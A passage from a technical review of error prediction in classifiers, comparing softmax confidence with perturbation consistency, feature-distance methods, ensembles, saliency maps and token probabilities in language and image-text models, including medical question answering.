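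The success of some vision transformers is just as hard to explain. Galil and colleagues found that some outperformed all other networks, while similar transformers with different training did not. Training data alone cannot explain this, since some of the successful transformers had no extra training images and other transformers with a similar amount of data did worse. Comparing their training settings led to no clear conclusion.

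The matched pairs are good evidence that distillation improves the ranking, but Galil and colleagues could not explain why it does, and they could compare only the pairs that developers happened to publish. Testing label smoothing properly would require training the same network several times with it and several times without it, keeping everything else fixed, and comparing AUROC at similar accuracy.

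## Controlled tests of what other signals add

The benchmarks tested each confidence score as a replacement for the predicted-class probability (MSP). But a classifier computes MSP anyway, so a user can also combine it with a second signal. The second signal is worth computing only if it separates correct predictions from errors among predictions with the same MSP.

### Why a good signal can add nothing

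Suppose a calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions, half at an MSP of 0.9 and half at 0.6. A second signal marks 10% of the images in the 0.9 group and 60% of those in the 0.6 group as unstable, but within each group it marks correct and wrong predictions at the same rate.

| MSP | Marked | Errors among marked | Unmarked | Errors among unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
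| 0.6 | 300 | 120 (40%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All | 350 | 125 (36%) | 650 | 125 (19%) |

Taken alone, the mark looks useful. Marked predictions are wrong almost twice as often as unmarked ones, and the AUROC is 0.60. But a user who knows the MSP learns nothing from it, because the error rate at each MSP is the same with or without the mark. In general, a signal $s$ adds nothing to an MSP of $m$ if

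$$P(\text{correct} \mid m, s) = P(\text{correct} \mid m)$$

One way to test whether a signal adds information beyond the predicted-class probability is to measure the signal's AUROC within narrow bands of that probability. Another is to fit a combined score with and without the signal and compare the two on new data. The second test can miss information if the signals are combined poorly, which may be why feature distance lowered AUROC in ShiftGuard.

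### Predictions that survive small image changes

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a classifier's errors can be predicted from how much its output changes when an image is slightly altered. They altered each image in six ways: a 2° rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of the six versions that keep the original label, and confidence deviation is the average change in MSP. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus confidence deviation. If five of six versions keep the label and MSP changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.94)/2, or 0.887.

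#### The flip inequality

Let $z$ be the logits of the original image, $z'$ those of an altered version, and $\Delta = z' - z$ the displacement. Let $a$ be the predicted class and $\gamma$ the margin, the gap between the two largest original logits. If the label flips to class $b$, then $z_b + \Delta_b \ge z_a + \Delta_a$. The runner-up is at least as close to $a$ as $b$ is, so

$$\gamma \le z_a - z_b \le \Delta_b - \Delta_a \le |\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b|$$

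For any two numbers, $(x+y)^2 \le 2(x^2+y^2)$, because the right side exceeds the left by $(x-y)^2$. Applying this to the two displacements gives

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the length of the displacement over all classes. In the earlier example with logits of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", the margin is 1, so a flip requires a displacement of at least 0.71. That is just enough if "cat" falls by 0.5 and "dog" rises by 0.5. A longer displacement need not cause a flip, since adding 5 to every logit leaves their order unchanged.

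The original output already contains the margin, so stability can add information only if correct and wrong predictions with the same original logits tend to change differently. Kalita and Singh prove that if they do not, no score that adds label stability and confidence deviation to the original logits can have a higher AUROC than the best score from those logits alone. That best score need not be MSP, so stability could still beat MSP in a network with badly estimated probabilities.

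#### Results on clean images

The experiments consisted of 201 evaluations across five groups of classifiers, with three random seeds per configuration. Most used ordinary photographs, and some used retinal scans. In the "frozen" networks, the weights learned from ImageNet stay fixed and only a new last layer is trained on the task.

| Classifiers | Evaluations | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, margin | AUROC, consistency score | AUROC, label stability |
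|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed collection of 13 networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Networks with five last layers | 36 | 0.851 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score did worse than MSP in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, it trailed by 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), even though it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Stronger image changes made the score perform worse. On the networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell from 0.903 at the mildest of five strengths to 0.755 at the strongest.

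A signal with a low AUROC can still add information to the margin, so Kalita and Singh also compared predictions with nearly equal margins. They divided the images of each frozen network into ten groups by margin and measured within each group whether errors had larger displacements than correct predictions. The AUROC averaged 0.515, close to chance, and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of 84 evaluations. Adding displacement and label stability to a model that already used the margin raised AUROC by 0.003. Label stability predicts errors when used alone mainly because predictions with small margins flip more often.

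Averaging the altered versions worked better than measuring their disagreement. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh averaged the outputs over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image. This gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP, and contradicted one of their recorded predictions. They suggest that averaging gives a better estimate of the class probabilities. But they also proved that the copies could beat the best score from the original logits only if they contained additional information about errors. MSP and the margin both scored about 0.92 on those logits, so this explanation is at least plausible. In the mixed collection of networks, averaging only matched MSP.

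The inequality also yields a guarantee about flips. The threshold is roughly the 95th percentile of $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest displacement of each image in an unlabelled sample. For a new image from the same source, the probability that its margin exceeds the threshold and its label still flips is at most 5%. The guarantee held in all 84 evaluations of frozen networks. Margins exceeded the threshold for 23% of the images, and the classifiers were right on 98.9% of these, compared with 82.6% of the rest. This difference in accuracy is not evidence that consistency predicts errors, because the rule is only a threshold on the margin of the original image.

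#### Gains under noise

Kalita and Singh expected consistency to help where the original output is misleading, and tested this with 19 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images. Across all 19, the consistency score was slightly below MSP (0.828 against 0.835), but on the four kinds of noise it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blur was the most useful single change, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Consistency also helped against images that an attacker had altered to mislead the classifier. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but far fewer of the attacks then succeeded.

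The benefit of combining consistency with confidence depended on the labelled images used to fit the combination.

| Images used to fit the combination | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Data that included other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |
| All kinds of damage except noise | 0.002 |

When the test images were blurred and the fitting images had other kinds of damage, adding consistency lowered AUROC by 0.046. Kalita and Singh conclude that consistency helps only under a shift that someone has already observed and labelled. That is slightly too strong, because the consistency score alone beat the margin on noisy images without any fitting. Someone who knows that a camera produces noisy pictures could therefore use the score without labels, but not someone who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect, because the score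 does worse than the margin on blurred images.

### CANARY: distances to images of the predicted class

Shin and Kim looked for extra information in the network's features. Their method, CANARY, leaves the network unchanged and works in four steps:

1. Take the features of all correctly classified training images and find the 512 directions in which they vary most, using principal component analysis. Remove these directions. With ViT-B/16's 768 features, this leaves a residual of 256 numbers.
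2. For a new image, compute the residual and its distance to the 100th nearest residual among the stored images of the predicted class.
3. Turn the distance and MSP into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images. Let $s_r$ be the share of those images with a larger distance, and $s_m$ the share whose MSP is no higher.
4. Combine the two with a weight $w$ chosen on clean validation images:

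$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

Suppose one prediction has $s_m = 0.40$ but lies unusually far from its class, with $s_r = 0.02$. Another has $s_m = 0.20$ and an ordinary distance, with $s_r = 0.60$. At $w = 0.80$ their scores are −1.52 and −1.39, so CANARY ranks the second higher although its MSP is lower. At $w = 0.95$ the scores are −1.07 and −1.55, so the first ranks higher, as it does by MSP alone.

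#### The 767 unseen directions

Shin and Kim motivate the method with a geometric argument. At any image, MSP rises fastest in one direction of the 768-dimensional feature space. Small steps in the 767 perpendicular directions leave MSP unchanged, to a first approximation. They call this a structural blind spot.

Any smooth function that turns 768 features into a single number has the same property wherever its slope is not zero. This includes the true probability that the prediction is correct, which is the best possible score from those features. The argument therefore shows only that a useful second signal must vary among images with the same MSP, not that MSP lacks anything. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the statement is local and gives only a necessary condition. They also note that 1,000 logits can preserve everything in 768 features, so information missing from MSP may still be in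 the logits.

#### The factorial experiment

To find out which feature signals help, Shin and Kim varied three choices separately: the method for computing the residual, the distance measure, and whether to compare an image with all training images or only with those of the predicted class. When they used the distance alone on ViT-B/16, restricting the comparison to the predicted class changed AUROC the most, by 0.056, compared with 0.021 for the residual method and 0.015 for the distance measure.

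Combining the distance with MSP shrank the advantage of the class-specific comparison to about 0.002 on every network. An image far from its predicted class often also resembles another class, and MSP already reflects that. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are unusually hard for networks, adding the class-specific comparison still improved on MSP for every network, while adding the comparison with all training images did worse than MSP alone on ViT-B/16. These results apply to a combination with one adjustable weight, and a more flexible combination might gain more from the same distance.

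#### Results under shift

The main test covered 385 conditions: five ImageNet networks, each tested on 77 kinds of shifted data. CANARY matched or improved on MSP's excess AURC in 382 of them and its AUROC in 379. The largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002, and the gains were small for most networks.

| Network | MSP's AUROC on clean images | Weight on MSP | Mean gain, all 77 conditions | Gain on ImageNet-R |
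|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.0012 | 0.0062 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.0045 | 0.0146 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.0079 | 0.0191 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.0088 | 0.0280 |

ImageNet-R consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. With EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, a random error had a higher MSP than a random correct prediction 18.7% of the time, while CANARY put such pairs in the wrong order 15.9% of the time. The improvement on ViT-B/16 would be hard to notice in use. The high weight on MSP helps explain why the gains are small and losses are rare, since a score that is mostly MSP ranks inputs much as MSP does.

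The count of 382 also gives little weight to natural images. Of each network's 77 conditions, 75 are artificial corruptions (15 kinds at five strengths), and only ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are natural. fDBD, which measures how close an image's features are to the boundaries between classes, had a higher AUROC than CANARY on ImageNet-R for all five networks. But fDBD did worse than MSP in most of the 385 conditions, and the Trust Score lost up to 0.133 in AUROC. CANARY's main advantage is that it was safe to add without knowing which shift to expect.

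Shin and Kim describe the shrinking gains as a "headroom law", meaning that CANARY adds less the better MSP already ranks errors on clean images. They compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. On shifted data, CANARY added 0.0042 to the version with an MSP AUROC of 0.865 and 0.0008 to the one with 0.878. Architecture can't explain this difference, but the training also changed the features, so the quality of MSP may not be the only factor. Among three sizes of vision transformer, whose clean AUROC ranged from 0.876 to 0.884, the gains were all close to 0.001 and showed no clear trend.

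More importantly, the weaker networks may not have needed features at all. Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 existing scores, but not with the tuned temperature or normalised maximum logit that Cattelan and Silva used to repair MSP. Some of the gain on EfficientNet-B4 may therefore come from information already in the logits. Repairing MSP first and then measuring how much the distance adds could settle this.

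CANARY cannot detect an image that looks typical of the wrong class, because the image's distance to that class is small. However, it needs little storage or computation. For ViT-B/16, the stored residuals take up about 0.6 GB, and scoring one image takes about 50 microseconds.

### Ensembles and dropout averaging

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks that start training from different random weights. Dropout averaging instead averages the outputs of repeated passes through one network. Both methods change some predictions, so a better AURC doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking. The FD-Shifts results for dropout averaging on CIFAR-100 are an example.

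Some evidence suggests that ensembles improve the ranking. In a test from *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, a second model predicts the classifier's loss. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) repeated this test at successive points in training. On CIFAR-100, the second model's advantage over MSP grew considerably, even with temperature scaling, but it hardly grew with an ensemble of five networks. On CIFAR-10, the advantage stayed small for every method, which suggests that MSP already contained most of the available information. However, the curves show only changes since the first pass through the data, so a curve could be flat even if the second model had an advantage from the start.

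A cleaner test would keep one network's predictions fixed and use the ensemble only to rank them. Kalita and Singh came close to this by averaging over image copies, which improved the ranking on the networks trained on CIFAR-10. The result from Asymmetric Duos also suggests that better ranking contributes to the gain. However, Kalita and Singh found almost no benefit from five last layers on the same frozen features (0.854 against 0.851). Such layers differ much less from one another than separately trained networks do.

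Even where an ensemble ranks errors better, a larger single network may do as well. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that disagreement among the members did not meaningfully improve uncertainty estimates on shifted data, and that a larger network could match the ensemble's benefits. Their result concerns uncertainty in general, so it does not settle how well ensembles rank individual errors, but it does mean that a fair test should compare the ensemble with a single network of similar accuracy.

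Dropout averaging has weaker support. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that the method's results depend heavily on the share of units switched off. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) compared five-network ensembles with 20 dropout passes, using recurrent networks, which process sequences. The ensembles had a much lower AURC in both settings, 0.148 against 0.256 and 0.136 against 0.239. But this may be only because the ensembles classified more accurately, and recurrent networks may behave differently from image classifiers. In *SpatialUQ* (2026), dropout averaging was close to chance on chest X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.536. That test counted the quarter of images with the worst Brier scores as failures, so it does not show how well the method predicts wrong labels.

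### Clean data, shifted data and a new hospital

On clean data, the controlled tests found that other signals added little to MSP or the margin, apart from the gain from averaging over image copies. There is more room for improvement under shift, but a combination of signals fitted on familiar data may not suit the new data. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. They trained two networks to look for 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart, in X-rays from one American hospital. They then tested the networks on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital, and two hospitals in Hanoi.

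Their signal measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest, on the theory that a network is probably wrong when its map concentrates elsewhere. They added this signal to a model that already used the margin and the agreement between altered copies of the image. The model's weights came from the training hospital. The table shows the change in AUROC for findings that the networks classified as present.

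| Test images | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | +0.002 | +0.000 |
| Second American hospital | −0.009 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | −0.023 | +0.002 |

The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 in any of the six cases. For the convolutional network, the relation between the map's concentration and correctness reversed in Hanoi. Concentrated maps had accompanied errors slightly more often at the training hospital, so the fitted model gave concentration a negative weight. That sign was wrong for Hanoi, where concentrated maps tended to accompany correct findings and concentration alone had an AUROC of 0.618. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the model with labels from Hanoi, the weight became positive, but AUROC rose by only 0.009, with an interval that included zero.

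Local labels helped more with findings that the networks had missed. At the second American hospital, refitting with the map raised AUROC by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. In Hanoi, the gain was 0.024 for the convolutional network. The maps therefore contained some extra information, but a hospital would have to label its own cases to use it.

CANARY showed no such reversals in its tests, perhaps because an unusual distance from the predicted class is a sign of error in many kinds of data. But its gains were not always larger than those from consistency features. On noisy ImageNet images, CANARY raised AUROC by 0.0002 to 0.007, depending on the network, while consistency features fitted on clean CIFAR-10 images raised it by 0.009 under noise. These gains are similar in size, although Shin and Kim present theirs as a success and Kalita and Singh present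 theirs as a failure to transfer. The datasets and networks differ too much to rank the two methods.

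## Tests on language models and image-text models

The classifiers in the earlier experiments learned a fixed list of classes during training, whereas the user of a large language model or an image-text model supplies the classes with each request. The model's ordinary outputs provide a probability for each class, and the baseline is again the largest of these probabilities.

### From answer options to class probabilities

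A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax. A multiple-choice prompt lists the options under letters and asks for one letter, so the letters act as class labels. One question in Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, asks how nitrogen can return directly from the atmosphere to the lithosphere. Suppose a model gives the four letters these probabilities:

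| Next token | Probability over the whole vocabulary | Rescaled to the four options |
|---|---|---|
| A (lightning) | 0.60 | 0.667 |
| B (cellular respiration) | 0.20 | 0.222 |
| C (air pollution) | 0.06 | 0.067 |
| D (condensation) | 0.04 | 0.044 |
| All other tokens | 0.10 | – |

The rescaled values come from dividing each letter's probability by 0.90, the total for the four letters. The predicted class is A, its probability is 0.667, and the correctness label is 1 because lightning is the right answer.

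Rescaling can change which answers look most certain. If a second question has 0.62 on one letter and 0.38 in total on the other three, its top probability is 0.62 with or without rescaling. It ranks above the nitrogen question before rescaling and below it afterwards. Plaut and colleagues did not rescale, so their scores also drop when a model gives more probability to outputs other than the letters.

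An image-text model such as CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a piece of text. Training on captioned images makes the two lists similar when the text fits the image. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a Siberian husky". The similarity $s_k$ between the image and each text replaces the logit, after division by a temperature $\tau$ that the model learned in training:

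$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose a photograph has similarities of 0.28 to "Siberian husky", 0.26 to "American Eskimo dog" and 0.20 to "mailbox", and $\tau$ is 0.01. The probabilities are 0.881, 0.119 and 0.0003. If the user leaves "American Eskimo dog" off the list, the probability of "Siberian husky" rises to 0.9997. The score therefore measures how much more similar the photograph is to one class than to the others on the list, and a wrong answer can get a probability near 1 if the list is poorly chosen.

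### Chat models up to 2024

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) ran well-known early tests of such probabilities. Plaut and colleagues report that these tests showed good calibration in language models that had only been pretrained, that is, trained to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues tested a single series of models and did not measure whether the largest probability tends to be lower for errors than for correct answers.

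Plaut and colleagues measured both for 14 chat models, which developers had trained further to answer users. They used two phrasings of the prompt and five multiple-choice datasets, with up to 6,000 questions from each. The table gives averages for six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3 | 69.4 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2 | 59.9 |
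| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 85.5 |

More accurate models generally ranked their errors better, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. But accuracy is only a rough guide to AUROC, which differed by 16 points between SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo even though they were equally accurate. Most models were clearly overconfident, and calibration error had no detectable relation to accuracy (correlation −0.21). The maximum logit did worse than the largest probability for 10 of the 12 models whose logits were available.

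When a response contained no recognisable answer, Plaut and colleagues counted it as wrong and set its confidence to zero. The confidence score detects these errors automatically, which can make error detection look better than it is for a model that often ignores the format. Only weak models such as Falcon 7B had trouble with the format, so this hardly affects the better results. Plaut and colleagues also used only 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold and let the models abstain below it. This substantially improved the scores under rules that subtracted one or two points for a wrong answer.

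### What training after pretraining does

The evidence fairly consistently links further training after pretraining to worse calibration. Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined one model with further training and found it badly calibrated, unlike their pretrained ones. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) compares five model families on four multiple-choice datasets and reports that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, worsened calibration in most families. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option for every question, though Mistral's models were an exception.

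The effect of this training on the ranking is less clear. Calibration error cannot establish the conclusion in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that near-constant probabilities are worthless as a signal for individual answers. Even probabilities above 0.999 can rank answers well if the software keeps enough digits, as the vision transformers in FD-Shifts showed.

Plaut and colleagues believe that fine-tuning distorts the information about errors without erasing it. Their AUROC values show that the good models retain a lot of this information. They tested only chat versions, so they could not measure how much the training had removed. Measuring that would require comparing the same model's AUROC before and after tuning, preferably on questions that both versions answer the same way.

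Developers can also train a model's confidence estimates directly. *CALIBER* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to calibrate a model's confidence before and after it reasons, and tests this on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. The larger model came within 0.014 of the best rival's AUROC on each of four benchmarks, and no rival beat it on both AUROC and calibration error. The paper warns that methods that improve one of these measures can damage the other.

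### Medical questions in 2026

The largest recent test was of decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on the 1,273 four-option questions in the MedQA test set. The table shows six of these models.

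| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Answers at 0.90 or above (%) | Errors among these (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1 | 0.895 | 77.0 | 2.7 |
| JEV 1.13 | 88.3 | 0.901 | 68.9 | 1.7 |
| Decider V1.1 27B | 87.8 | 0.901 | 75.6 | 3.0 |
| Solar Decide | 82.6 | 0.811 | 79.9 | 10.8 |
| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9 | 0.791 | 59.1 | 12.8 |
| Kev 4B | 67.7 | 0.784 | 15.6 | 3.0 |

The pattern from 2024 holds for these newer models. Across all 13, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.93. Calibration again does not follow accuracy. Kev 4B is the least accurate of the 13, but its answers with a probability of 0.90 or above are about as reliable as Decider's. Solar Decide is much more accurate than Kev 4B overall, but only 89.2% of its answers in that range were correct, compared with 98.3% for JEV. The two models' average probabilities for these answers were almost the same,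 at 97.9% for Solar Decide and 98.2% for JEV.

A doctor who checks every JEV answer below 0.90 reviews 396 answers, which contain 134 of JEV's 149 errors. With the same threshold for Solar Decide, the doctor reviews 256 answers, which contain only 111 of its 221 errors. A threshold chosen for one model therefore cannot be reused for another.

The probabilities also varied when Freyer and colleagues repeated the questions. JEV returned exactly the same probability for its chosen answer in all three runs on only 45% of the questions, though the average change between two runs was small, about 0.015. An answer with a probability near the threshold could therefore pass in one run and fail in another. Four of the 13 models, including Luna Decisions, returned identical probabilities every time.

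Most generative models in the study answered more accurately than Decider, though the study collected no probabilities from them. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong on 3.1% of all the questions. Decider had about the same error rate on the three-quarters of the questions where it was confident, but it needed a doctor for the rest. Decider was faster and cost less than a hundredth as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, but its good error prediction did not otherwise make up for its lower accuracy. MedQA is public, so some models may have been trained on its questions.

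A model's calibration can change with the task. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested models on 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations and 52 harder case descriptions with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses. On the examination questions in English, JEV's average probability matched its accuracy of 91.9%, and its AUROC was 0.916. On the cases, its average probability was 65.9% but its accuracy was 50.0%, and its AUROC was 0.737. GPT-6 Luna was underconfident on the questions and overconfident on the cases, where it still had an AUROC of 0.876. The AUROC values for the cases are imprecise because JEV made only 26 errors there and Luna 19, but the change in JEV's calibration is large.

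The predicted-class probability is a much worse predictor of errors for weaker models. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the largest option probability had an AUROC of 0.736 in English and 0.648 in Arabic for Qwen, and 0.615 and 0.595 for Jais. Jais was wrong on 43% of even the fifth of English questions where it was most confident. The English and Arabic tests used different questions, so the lower AUROCs in Arabic may not be due to language. In all four cases, the largest probability had a slightly higher AUROC than the gap between the top two probabilities, by 0.002 for Qwen and about 0.015 for Jais.

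### ViLU, a learned predictor for image-text models

In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict CLIP's errors. Its inputs are CLIP's representations of the image and of the predicted class name, plus a mixture of the representations of all the class names, weighted according to the image. A small network turns these into a probability of error. It learns from labels that mark each CLIP prediction as right or wrong, with extra weight on errors when they are rare.

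CLIP did not train on the labelled images of each dataset, so it makes errors on them at about the same rate as on new images, and the usual shortage of errors does not arise. Its average accuracy over the 13 datasets was 62.7%. The larger supply of errors may also explain why correctness labels worked better than a graded target, the reverse of what Corbière and colleagues found. On ImageNet, ViLU had an AUROC of 89.5% with correctness labels and 85.7% when trained to predict CLIP's loss.

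The largest probability, which the paper calls maximum concept matching, was hard to beat without such training. It averaged an AUROC of 81.8% over the 13 datasets, against 80.2% for entropy and 81.6% for DOCTOR. A learned predictor given only the image did worse than the largest probability on ImageNet (78.7% against 80.8%). Adding CLIP's predicted class to its input raised this to 88.8%, so an error predictor evidently needs that information. Adding the mixture of class names as well brought only another 0.7 points.

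ViLU came first on all 13 datasets when it had trained on labelled images from the same dataset, but its advantage mostly disappeared without such training. The table gives the false positive rate (in percent, lower is better) at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. The last two columns show a version of ViLU that also receives the largest probability as an input.

| Dataset | Largest probability | ViLU, trained on this dataset | ViLU, trained on web captions | ViLU, trained on 12 datasets together |
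|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.1 | 7.7 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.3 | 35.4 | 59.9 | 50.3 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 68.7 | 18.2 | 48.8 | 70.8 |
| Flowers102 | 68.0 | 5.1 | 67.4 | 45.9 |
| OxfordPets | 59.9 | 24.5 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| Food101 | 63.3 | 28.5 | 67.4 | 36.2 |

Lafon and colleagues write that ViLU, after training on web captions, beat the largest probability on all 12 datasets in this test. In their results, however, it did better on eight and worse on four, with an average of 68.6% against 70.5% for the largest probability (lower is better). Training ViLU on the 12 datasets together improved its average to 63.1%, but it still did worse than the largest probability on five of them.

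A change in the style of the images had a similar effect. After training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ViLU had a false positive rate of 73.1% on sketches of the same classes, slightly worse than the 70.9% of the largest probability. Training on five labelled sketches per class reduced ViLU's rate to 54.4%. On ImageNet, ViLU needed only 2.5% of the training images to outperform the largest probability. Someone with labels for their task therefore has good reason to use ViLU, but they could also use those labels to train a better classifier on CLIP's features, which would prevent errors instead of flagging them. Without labels, the largest probability remains a reasonable choice.

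### Predicting errors from the input text

A language model also assigns probabilities to the text it reads, and it may misunderstand unusual text. The surprisal of a token is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave it after the preceding text, so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) tested whether surprisal predicts a model's errors before it answers. Seven models were tested on five datasets that required them to interpret idioms, metaphors and similar expressions in context.

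Mi and colleagues trained logistic regression and a small neural network on the surprisal of the sentence, the entropy of the model's predictions at each token, and two related measures. A second version added the same measures for the difficult expression, which the datasets mark. Simpler baselines, such as the average largest probability per token, often had an F1 of zero. These baselines, like the other measures, were computed on the input text, so the experiment did not test whether the probabilities of the answers gave any signal.

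An F1 of zero means that the detector caught no errors at its threshold, which easily happens when most answers are correct. The score may still contain information. A detector that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate $e$, so its F1 is $2e/(1+e)$. The table compares this value with the neural network's results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. All values are percentages.

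| Dataset | Error rate | Average largest probability | Sentence measures | With the marked expression | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE (idioms) | 16.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| MOH-X (metaphors) | 13.9 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 11.8 | 24.4 |
| TroFi (metaphors) | 33.1 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 35.2 | 49.7 |
| PUB 14 (metonymy) | 78.6 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 88.0 |
| ConMeC (metonymy) | 37.7 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 40.4 | 54.8 |

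Mi and colleagues emphasise the rise from zero, but flagging every example as an error matches or beats nearly every result. Flagging everything also accounts for some of the very high scores. Llama-3.2-1B got 97.8% of the ConMeC examples wrong, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 98.9%, exactly what the paper reports for most of its detectors. The best evidence of a real signal is from Llama-3.2-3B on idioms, where the sentence measures reached 78.0%, compared with about 61% for flagging everything. However, the average log probability of the sentence already reached 76.2%. AUROC would have shown whether the measures rank errors above correct answers at all.

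The approach could still be useful as a warning before the model generates an answer. But it needs the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, which Mi and colleagues acknowledge are hard to obtain from closed models.

### Free-form answers, reasoning and missing probabilities

Most of these tests used multiple choice because it gives each question one correct label. A correct free-form answer can be worded in many ways. If a model gives "lightning" a probability of 0.30, "lightning strikes" 0.25 and "a bolt of lightning" 0.20, no wording exceeds 0.30, although the three express the same correct answer and total 0.75. Length also lowers an answer's probability, since 20 tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.12. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) therefore uses mathematics problems, whose final answers a program can check. It finds that the quality of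 the score depends on the choice of tokens and the way of combining them.

For other free-form answers, a person or another model has to judge correctness, and the judge's mistakes affect the measured AUROC. Suppose 10% of the answers are wrong and a confidence score ranks every one of them below every correct answer. If the judge mislabels a random 5% of the answers, about a third of the answers it marks wrong are actually correct, and the measured AUROC falls from 1 to 0.84.

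Giving the model a fixed list of options removes the need for a judge, but the list can omit the right answer. In 18 further cases, Madrid-García and colleagues offered only wrong diagnoses. A threshold of 0.90 still accepted at least one wrong answer for six of the nine model settings. Adding "None of the above" as an option helped little, and GPT-6 Sol never chose it.

Reasoning before the answer creates another difficulty. Once a model has written "so the answer must be B", the letter B is almost certain to come next, whether or not the reasoning was sound. If $r$ stands for a possible reasoning text, the probability that the model ends up with B is

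$$P(B) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(B \mid r)$$

Suppose 70% of the reasoning texts a model might write lead to B and 30% to C, and each text gives its letter a probability of 0.99. The final token's probability is then 0.99 every time, although the model would choose B only about 70% of the time. Running dropout on the answer tokens does not solve this if the reasoning stays fixed, as *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* acknowledges for its own dropout scores.

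Some providers do not release token probabilities, so a user may instead ask the model to state its confidence. On the 52 rheumatology cases, GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.872, close to the 0.876 of GPT-6 Luna's token probabilities. The stated probabilities of two much smaller models had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.62. Madrid-García and colleagues take this as evidence for using token probabilities, but the small models also differed in size and accuracy. Comparing each small model's stated probabilities with its own token probabilities would separate the effect of the method from the effects of size and accuracy.

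The other substitute is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree, which estimates $P(B)$ over different reasoning texts. This detects an error only if the model's answer changes between runs. GPT-6 Sol changed its answer in 6 of the 52 cases over three runs. It made 12 errors in the first run, so it repeated at least 6 of them in both later runs.

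## Evidence from human review and deployed systems

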